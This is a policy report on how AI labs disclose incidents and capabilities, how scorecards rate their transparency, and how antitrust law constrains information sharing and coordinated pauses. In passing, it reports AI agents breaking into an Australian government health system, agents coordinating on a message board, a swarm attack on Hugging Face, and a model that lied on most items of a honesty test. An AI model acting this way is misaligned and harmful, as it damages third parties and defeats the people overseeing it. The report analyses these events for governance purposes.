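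In terms of the action cycle, the message did not fit the recipient's routines. Australia could fix this cheaply with a known contact for AI incidents. Even without one, OpenAI could have done better by stating in the first line that its agent had broken in.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly that OpenAI had taken too long, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

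The disclosure led a government to act, but months after the breach and mostly because the warning came so late. An earlier warning would have been more useful, because Services Australia could have closed the flaw in August, before another attacker found it.

### The cryptography notices

Governments learned much faster about a different kind of discovery. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

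By then, two governments had responded. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that on December 2 the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The US had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

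This is capability disclosure because it reveals what unreleased models can do, but it also works like an incident report because it shows people what to repair. The information went to suitable recipients. The US agency that advises on secure networks knew what to do with a flaw in encryption, and British and American intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for about 80 years. Neither the OECD nor the network of AI institutes appears in these accounts.

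The British confirmation also gave outsiders a form of verification. They could not check the claim themselves because the labs were keeping its details secret, but a government agency that had been briefed on those details could vouch for it. Coe and Vaynman suggested a similar role for a third party in arms control.

Both labs also responded to their own findings by moving up their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. The joint announcement helped, because each lab now knows that the other takes the problem seriously, and their customers know that both do.

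This route favours governments that are close to Washington. A weakness in common encryption is also useful to spies, and the National Security Agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. A government outside the American circle of allies also has banks and hospitals to protect, but it would have to act on a public statement that does not name the algorithm. Labs could hardly send the details to every government at once, because some would use them for an attack. It is probably right to share this kind of information with only a small group at first, while the public advice to change standards protects everyone else.

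The two cases differ in too many ways to show that one procedure is better. The labs had strong reason to take credit for a mathematical discovery, while OpenAI had little reason to report an embarrassing break-in quickly. But the comparison suggests that security agencies with existing relationships can pass on an urgent warning within days, and that getting a lab to report bad news about itself takes longer.

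### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration that promises better alerts. Most of the declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), concerns testing and responsibility. Developers agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training and internal use. Signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

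The third part of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains the promise on alerts. Signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and say they are committed to information sharing and early warning. In the softer operative sentence, they "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

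This is broader than any of the laws. It covers cyber incidents, cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. It also covers warnings between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. If the signatories did all this, AISI might have heard from Anthropic in July, and the Australian government from OpenAI in August.

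But the declaration sets no deadline, names no contact for alerts, and specifies no consequences for a lab that stays silent. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and it could take as long again and still claim that its information was timely. The Call is best judged as an agreement to negotiate an alert system, and the useful test is whether the signatories publish a list of contacts and a common definition of an incident within the next year.

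It isn't entirely clear who signed the joint declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the statement is open to new endorsements. The French and Dutch versions of the text include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

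The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Australia is on neither list.

The American absence does less damage to the flow of information than it may seem, since two leading American labs signed for themselves and the US government shared the cryptographic findings in December without having promised anything. But it does make that flow less reliable. Britain was briefed because the US chose to brief it, and a government that cannot count on the next briefing has to prepare as if it will not come. The US government is also likely to be the first to learn of the most dangerous capabilities, so alerts in a system without it would often start only once a second government had learned of them.

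China's absence leaves a bigger gap. Chinese labs have not signed the EU code or the Paris Call, and their government is not in the G7 or the network of institutes. If an AI agent at a Chinese lab broke into foreign systems, other governments would probably learn about it from the victims or from their own spies. American labs are also unlikely to warn Chinese ones about a fault they may share.

Of the arrangements described here, only the AI Act places the same duty on American and Chinese labs. A Chinese company with a sufficiently capable model on the EU market has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as OpenAI does, whether or not it has signed any voluntary commitments. The Commission could then send a general warning to every developer it supervises, even if Washington and Beijing did not trust each other. For this to work, the Commission would have to find out about unreported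 incidents and be willing to fine a Chinese company for failing to report them.

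## Studies of what AI companies publish and whether it can be checked

Reporting laws in America and Europe rely largely on documents that the labs write themselves. Labs had already published similar documents voluntarily for years, and researchers have scored companies mostly on what those documents tell the public about capabilities and safety practices. But a rival or a government can adjust to what a lab is doing only if the documents are true, comparable with what other labs report, and available in time to act on.

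### Three scorecards

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined whether companies disclose 100 facts about their main model, from the electricity used to train it to the results of risk tests. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, a panel of experts graded companies' safety practices. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024.

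| | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| Criteria | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in six domains, each domain graded A+ to F | 30 yes-or-no indicators |
| Evidence | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own search for the other six | Public documents, and survey answers from five companies | What the companies had published by the end of 2024 |
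| Average | 41 out of 100 | 1.27 points, a D | 53% |
| Highest | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, C+ | OpenAI, 83% |
| Lowest | Midjourney and xAI, 14 | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F | Apple, 13% |

OpenAI came first in the White House scoring and second in the Safety Index. In the Transparency Index it was in a middle group that averaged 36, and among the six companies covered by all three editions, only Meta scored lower. The results differ because the studies measure different things. A third of the Transparency Index concerns training data, computing power and other inputs, and OpenAI earned at most 3 of those 34 points.

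The Transparency Index is the only one of the three with a long enough record to show a trend, but the trend is hard to interpret. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2024, companies submitted their own reports for the first time, and on average they made new information public on about 17 indicators. In 2025, the researchers added 55 new indicators, left only 9 unchanged and required more detail, while the number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 to 7. Changes in the questionnaire therefore explain part of the movement in the average. But some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

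Companies also look more open if they put effort into responding to the researchers. After the researchers sent companies their provisional results, the companies' corrections and additions raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The Safety Index depends more on judgement. Seven reviewers graded the domains they knew best and weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Each of the top three companies got its best grade in information sharing, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But half of that domain's ten indicators record whether a company joined a voluntary scheme, such as the EU code or the institute's own survey. One records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could oppose that prohibition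 and still disclose more than any other. Only one indicator covers telling governments and other labs about serious incidents.

### Published or true

The White House scoring shows that what companies publish can differ greatly from what they do. Companies averaged only 17% on their promise to protect their models' weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments. A lab with excellent security would therefore have scored zero if it had published nothing about it.

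A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their models. They attribute the difference partly to their own index, which led some companies to publish information they had kept private. This is a small success for disclosure, but the companies could do this without improving their security.

The Transparency Index also shows which kinds of information companies give the public most readily:

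| Content | Companies, out of 13, that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Results of capability tests: 12. Code and prompts for repeating them: 2 |
| Safety practices | Results of risk tests at release: 4. Code and prompts for repeating them: 1. Evidence of how well safeguards work: 3 |
| Plans | Roadmap of coming models, features or products: 9. Thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable: 7 |
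| Incidents | No separate count; companies averaged 43% on a group of seven indicators that includes two on incidents |

Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results because these help sell the product, and hold back risk results because they could invite lawsuits. This is close to the opposite of what would help coordination. In the racing models, a lab can cut its precautions when it learns that a rival is close behind, and it learns this from capability scores. Information about precautions is scarcer, though it might correct a lab's mistaken belief that a rival is skimping on them.

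None of the three studies can verify whether a disclosure is true. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, but truthful reports can still omit incidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July. By June, one of OpenAI's teams knew about its agents' message board, but the reviewers did not. Anthropic could not have told the reviewers about its own earliest incident, because it had not yet found it.

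*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats dishonest reporting as a smaller concern. It accepts that outsiders can hardly confirm a report about a lab's internal models without access to them, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That is plausible for outright lies, which SB 53 punishes, but less convincing for omissions, such as leaving out an unfavorable test result or never running the test. The paper sensibly suggests that companies publish redacted versions of the confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that they already write for California, which would take little extra work.

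The scorecards are also too slow for a lab to act on. The 2025 Transparency Index took a year to produce and came out in December, but it described each company's flagship model as of May.

### Frameworks compared with releases

Because the frameworks that SB 53 requires are public, anyone can compare them with what the companies release. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind September's complaint about OpenAI, does this regularly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several of its cases:

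- **OpenAI.** In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. By OpenAI's reading, the safeguards apply only if a model can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure.
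- **Google.** On February 12, it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.
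- **xAI.** Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. This was before SB 53 took effect.

These are a critic's findings, and the companies dispute at least two of them. But even by the companies' own accounts, a rival that planned around the published frameworks would have been wrong. A lab that read OpenAI's document and assumed the safeguards were in place would have overestimated its competitor's precautions. A lab that watched only Google's public test scores would have seen the jump in ability a week before the matching safety report came out.

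Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made detailed promises to add specific safeguards or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and, according to Gallagher, much thinner document to satisfy the law. The detailed promises stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 a new version of the policy dropped the commitment to pause. Penalties for breaking a framework give companies a reason to put less in it, so a law that makes these promises binding can also make them vaguer.

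Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting otherwise would have meant a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a lab whose test results can force it to stop has a motive to interpret them in its own favor, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether it did.

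Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the four now make pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. A conditional pledge could still be more useful for mutual adjustment than an unconditional one that nobody believes, because rivals would know what would change the lab's behaviour, but only if they can check the condition. The institute found that the labs' recent statements in favour of a joint pause do not define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

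Companies can also revise a framework without announcing it, which *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure. SB 53 now requires large developers to announce material changes.

### Two labs and one test

A regulator or rival who wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's o3 would give more help to someone making a biological weapon would have to take the companies' figures as they stand, because neither company published the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk test. These should be among the easier models to compare. Of the five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored in the Transparency Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI published risk results when they released their models, and both named the outside parties they had hired to look for risks.

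Published scores can mislead when companies test their models differently, as an example with invented figures shows. Alder reports that its model correctly answered 60% of a set of questions about laboratory problems in biology, with one try per question. Birch reports 92% on the same set, which makes its model look much more dangerous. But Birch gave its model five tries at each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. A model with a 40% chance of success on each try would score 92% this way, since 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. On a single try, Birch's model would score about 40%, below Alder's 60%.

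One lab might also have tested its model with safeguards on and the other with them off, or the two might have given their models different tools. If Birch had instead run a trial with people and reported that those with access to its model did twice as well as those with only a search engine, the two labs' figures would not be on the same scale. The Safety Index has separate indicators for how openly a lab explains its methods of drawing out a model's abilities, for trials with people, and for independent review of the results. A reader needs to know about all three before comparing scores.

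Real figures in the same unit can be awkward too. IBM and Writer, two of the three highest scorers in the Transparency Index, were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build:

| | IBM | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10 million | $7–8 million |
| As the company broke it down | $4 million for data, $2 million for trial runs to choose settings, $2 million for the final run, $2 million for later training and experiments | About $6 million for computing, about $1.5 million for research and development |
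| Split between data, experiments and final run, as Wan and colleagues read it | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0%, 20%, 80% |

Writer may have spent nothing on data, or it may have counted the cost under another heading. The figures do not show which, even though both companies answered the same question for the same researchers.

A regulator can compare two companies' models better than a rival can. The European AI Office receives random samples from each test and can ask for access to a model, so it could run the same questions on both companies' models. Rivals who have only the public reports could get most of the benefit if labs agreed on a shared set of questions and a fixed number of tries, and published those results alongside any others they wanted to report.

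### What experts would ask for

The Safety Index's seven expert reviewers wrote recommendations for each company. They want the four leading American labs to set measurable risk thresholds, Google DeepMind to undergo independent audits, and Meta to make its framework auditable. They recommend that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and that it assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company. They ask DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and the Chinese company Z.ai to publish full safety frameworks.

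These recommendations are specific, and a company could act on most of them within months. But the institute chose the reviewers and did not ask them to rank disclosures, so the list records what seven informed people noticed was missing, but not whether they would give up a public framework for a confidential incident report.

Wang and colleagues base their advice on how hard the commitments were to score. For example, almost any lab could claim to have kept a promise to advance AI safety research. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, and that companies report after about six months on what they did, separating what they changed because of the commitment from what they would have done anyway. Without that distinction, it is hard to credit SB 53, or any other scheme, with an improvement.

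Asking labs to notify authorities is in some tension with asking them to inform everyone. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to private disclosure, which it argues cannot produce the same trust as public disclosure. The Midas Project's cases support this view, since the group could make its comparisons only because the frameworks and model reports were public. Incident details that would help an attacker are better disclosed privately.

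### Access on the lab's terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as outside experts with "deep, secure access to non-public information" judging a company against relevant standards and verifying its claims about safety and security. Verification is more important for mutual adjustment, because a rival that knows a claim is true can apply its own standards to it. Similarly, the Danish concrete suppliers needed only to trust the invoices.

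Checking a company against standards shows little if the company wrote them to be easy to meet. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the document it published for SB 53, because Anthropic wrote undemanding standards for itself. She points to financial accounting, where a specialist board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, argues in reply that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Both can be right, because a board of specialists could revise its rules much more often than a legislature.

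Labs still largely decide what outsiders may examine. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of its agents' activity, a period that began weeks after the first warnings, as Mission Local notes. The kind of access also determines what an evaluator can find. An evaluator who can only prompt a model and read its answers can test it for dangerous knowledge, but would never see the internal test records in which Anthropic found its three incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how access affects what evaluators can find, and cites a Reuters report from October on "a fight over what gets made public" behind the industry's calls for independent reviews.

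Another concern is whether evaluators are independent of the labs they assess. The Future of Life Institute's latest survey asks labs to describe any financial, governance or commercial ties with each outside evaluator, so that readers can judge how far to trust a favourable verdict. There are also few experts, and some move between evaluating labs and working for them. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House scoring, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that he took no part in the index after that, and that a co-author reviewed his earlier contributions.

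Illinois will require yearly independent audits from January 2027. California has passed two laws that set up a system for certifying AI auditors but don't require audits, and the state has until January 1, 2029 to get its registry fully running, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Until then, a company there can choose a friendly auditor whose competence the state hasn't checked.

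### What staff may tell an evaluator

An outside evaluator depends on the lab's staff to explain what its records mean and point out what is missing. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

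OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

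The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to know what information was shared and what OpenAI had agreed with METR.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules. Labs hold details of unreleased models that a competitor or a hostile government would want, and they would invite fewer evaluators if any employee could decide what to hand over. But whoever is right about these three, staff who can't tell what they may share will say less. Evaluators then won't hear informally that one set of records is incomplete, or that a team was worried about something in May.

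SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to a private organisation such as METR, and company policies may not be reliable. The Safety Index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Labs and evaluators could remove much of the doubt by stating in their access agreements which subjects staff may discuss freely, and by publishing those terms. Readers of an evaluator's report would then know which questions the staff had been free to answer.

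## Information sharing between AI labs and the limits set by competition law

An AI researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may want to warn a counterpart at a rival lab. The researcher's employer may forbid it, and so may competition law, because private dealings between rivals raise suspicion of collusion. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a channel their lawyers accept, which they agreed to use for sharing information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. It does not cover their plans, which they would need to share to coordinate a slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of four labs discussed a slowdown in public instead, and some of their customers sued within a week.

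### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the Forum's six members, all large American AI or technology companies, agreed to exchange safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share three kinds of information, and only with one another:

- flaws in models and safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
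- threats to the models, including who is trying to break into them and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, help with biological weapons, or acting autonomously

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. They include detecting threats, planning for incidents, designing tests and training a model to close a known safety gap. If Alder sends Birch 500 prompts that defeat its safeguards, Birch may train its own model to refuse them but may not use them to win Alder's customers.

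This limit is harder to apply to capabilities. Suppose Alder warns that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in common software. Birch can use the warning to prepare its defences, but its managers also learn that Alder is ahead, and they can hardly ignore this when they schedule their next release. In the racing models, rivals cut their precautions when they learn that the lead is narrow.

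None of the three categories covers plans. No member has to tell the others when it will train or release a model, or what would make it stop. Incidents are not a category either, although an incident may reveal a flaw that belongs to one. Labs outside the Forum receive none of the shared information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum's members include no startups, and that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not a member either. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

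The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum added that the first year had led to "concrete" improvements at member firms.

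Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the Forum gives no example of a lab fixing a flaw after another lab warned it. The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but it could publish how many warnings members sent and how often a recipient changed something, much as NASA counts its aviation alerts. The events of July 2026 offer only a little outside evidence. All four labs with cases linked to Irregular's tests belong to the Forum, but the warnings they are known to have received came from a public post and from Irregular itself, and none of the four has mentioned the Forum's channel.

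### Copying by Chinese labs

The best-documented exchange through the Forum concerns distillation, training a model on another model's answers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that Chinese labs were doing this to their models on an industrial scale, often by deceptive means. The copying threatens their business, but it also creates a safety problem because Chinese labs often let anyone download the resulting models, which lack the filters that surround the originals. On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts.

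Sharing helps because each lab sees only part of a copier's activity. Suppose a copier sends the same 10,000 questions to each of three labs from hundreds of accounts. Each lab might mistake the accounts for ordinary customers, but the labs would notice the pattern if they compared records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests sharing account details, network origins and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a code computed from a text. If two labs have the same code, they know they received the same question, and neither has to show the other what a customer wrote.

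The labs seem to have stopped at detecting distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said in testimony quoted by Just Security that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Labs might counter it by deciding together which accounts to block, or by offering a new model only to trusted partners at first. One lab can restrict a release this way on its own, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos, but if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, the copier can use that one. A joint delay would work better, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to hold back a product.

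The US Justice Department has not said what information AI labs can share without violating antitrust law. Ten days after Bloomberg's report, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the exchange, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He said his division was monitoring collaboration in AI and was open to "creative solutions".

### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

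Competition authorities worry that rivals who know one another's plans will compete less. If Birch privately tells Alder that its next model will not be ready before March, Alder can stop hurrying and postpone the price cut it had planned for January. This hurts customers even if neither company has promised anything. Danish concrete suppliers similarly raised their prices once they could see one another's discounts.

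The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) by Nicholas Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

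An exchange of jailbreaks should do well under the rule of reason, since it makes every lab's product safer and tells rivals little about prices or release dates. A joint pause, however, is at least in form an agreement to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that the law ordinarily condemns such agreements per se. It made an exception for the colleges because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some restraints, but it still struck down their rules under the rule of reason. Labs would find it hard to claim the same exception, since they already sell AI models without agreeing on restraints.

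Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Labs that agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would make much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might see AI differently because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

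The law also discourages cooperation that a court would probably allow. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe its customers three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not. A lab's lawyers therefore have reason to refuse or delay approval, and a researcher who only wanted to describe a flaw gives up. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why they left out unreleased models.

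It is uncertain how much information sharing competition law prevents. Much of the evidence comes from the labs, from remarks their employees make off the record, and from people who want the law changed. Just Security's article comes from the last group, since its authors developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of a bill. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep labs from cooperating. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law also does not explain why Google said nothing about its Gemini cases for seven weeks, because a company can publish its own failures without a rival's consent.

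### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for coordinated pauses. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models. They resume once they have understood and reduced the danger. Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on who makes promises to whom:

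| Arrangement | Whom each lab has to answer to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Only the public | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | The auditor | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| The labs sign an agreement with one another | Its rivals | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
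| A law orders labs to stop at certain thresholds | The government | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead notes that the same features that would make a pause hold would also prove an illegal agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating. A written promise, a duty to notify, inspections and a penalty for leaving would all help persuade Alder that Birch had really stopped, but the subscribers' lawyers could use each of them as evidence in court.

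Joint offers to the government can raise the same problem. Just Security describes a recent executive order that asks labs to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. If several labs were willing to give 90 days, but each feared losing customers by doing so alone, their lawyers would probably stop them from jointly agreeing to 90 days.

### Guidelines and safe harbours

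For 24 years, companies could consult the government's Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which described "safety zones" for joint projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

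In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Respondents including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and scholars at several free-market think tanks asked for guidance on AI security. New guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but they would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a specific plan. The answer often takes months, so a review might suit a standing agreement on testing but not a warning about a newly discovered jailbreak.

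Felstead suggests that Congress widen a law that already protects joint research. Under that law, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger.

Cybersecurity offers another model. In April 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law stating that such sharing does not violate antitrust law. On July 23, 2026, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would cover six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction,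 loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would let labs share information about these risks, help one another, and jointly delay developing or releasing a model.

The bill contains several safeguards against collusion:

- Labs must notify the Justice Department before a joint delay.
- They must have internal controls on what they do with information from rivals.
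- If sued, they must prove that they acted in good faith and *exclusively* to address a listed risk.
- The department can ask a court to stop a joint action that violates antitrust law, and a court can also stop one that is likely to increase the risk.

Just Security concludes that companies would be highly unlikely to abuse these protections. That seems right, but the third safeguard might also make lawyers reluctant to rely on them. A lab that is behind benefits whenever the leader waits, and the leader benefits if nobody overtakes it during the delay, so a plaintiff could nearly always suggest a second motive. The labs would have to disprove it in court, and the cost of a long lawsuit is already much of what deters them.

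For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance, partly because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. The Chamber published the comments without names or a count of votes, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

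### Six days in September

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents might do if it were more capable. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training, but giving labs time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He proposed three steps:

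1. Each lab gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever the others did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

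For the second step, Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay's proposals. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

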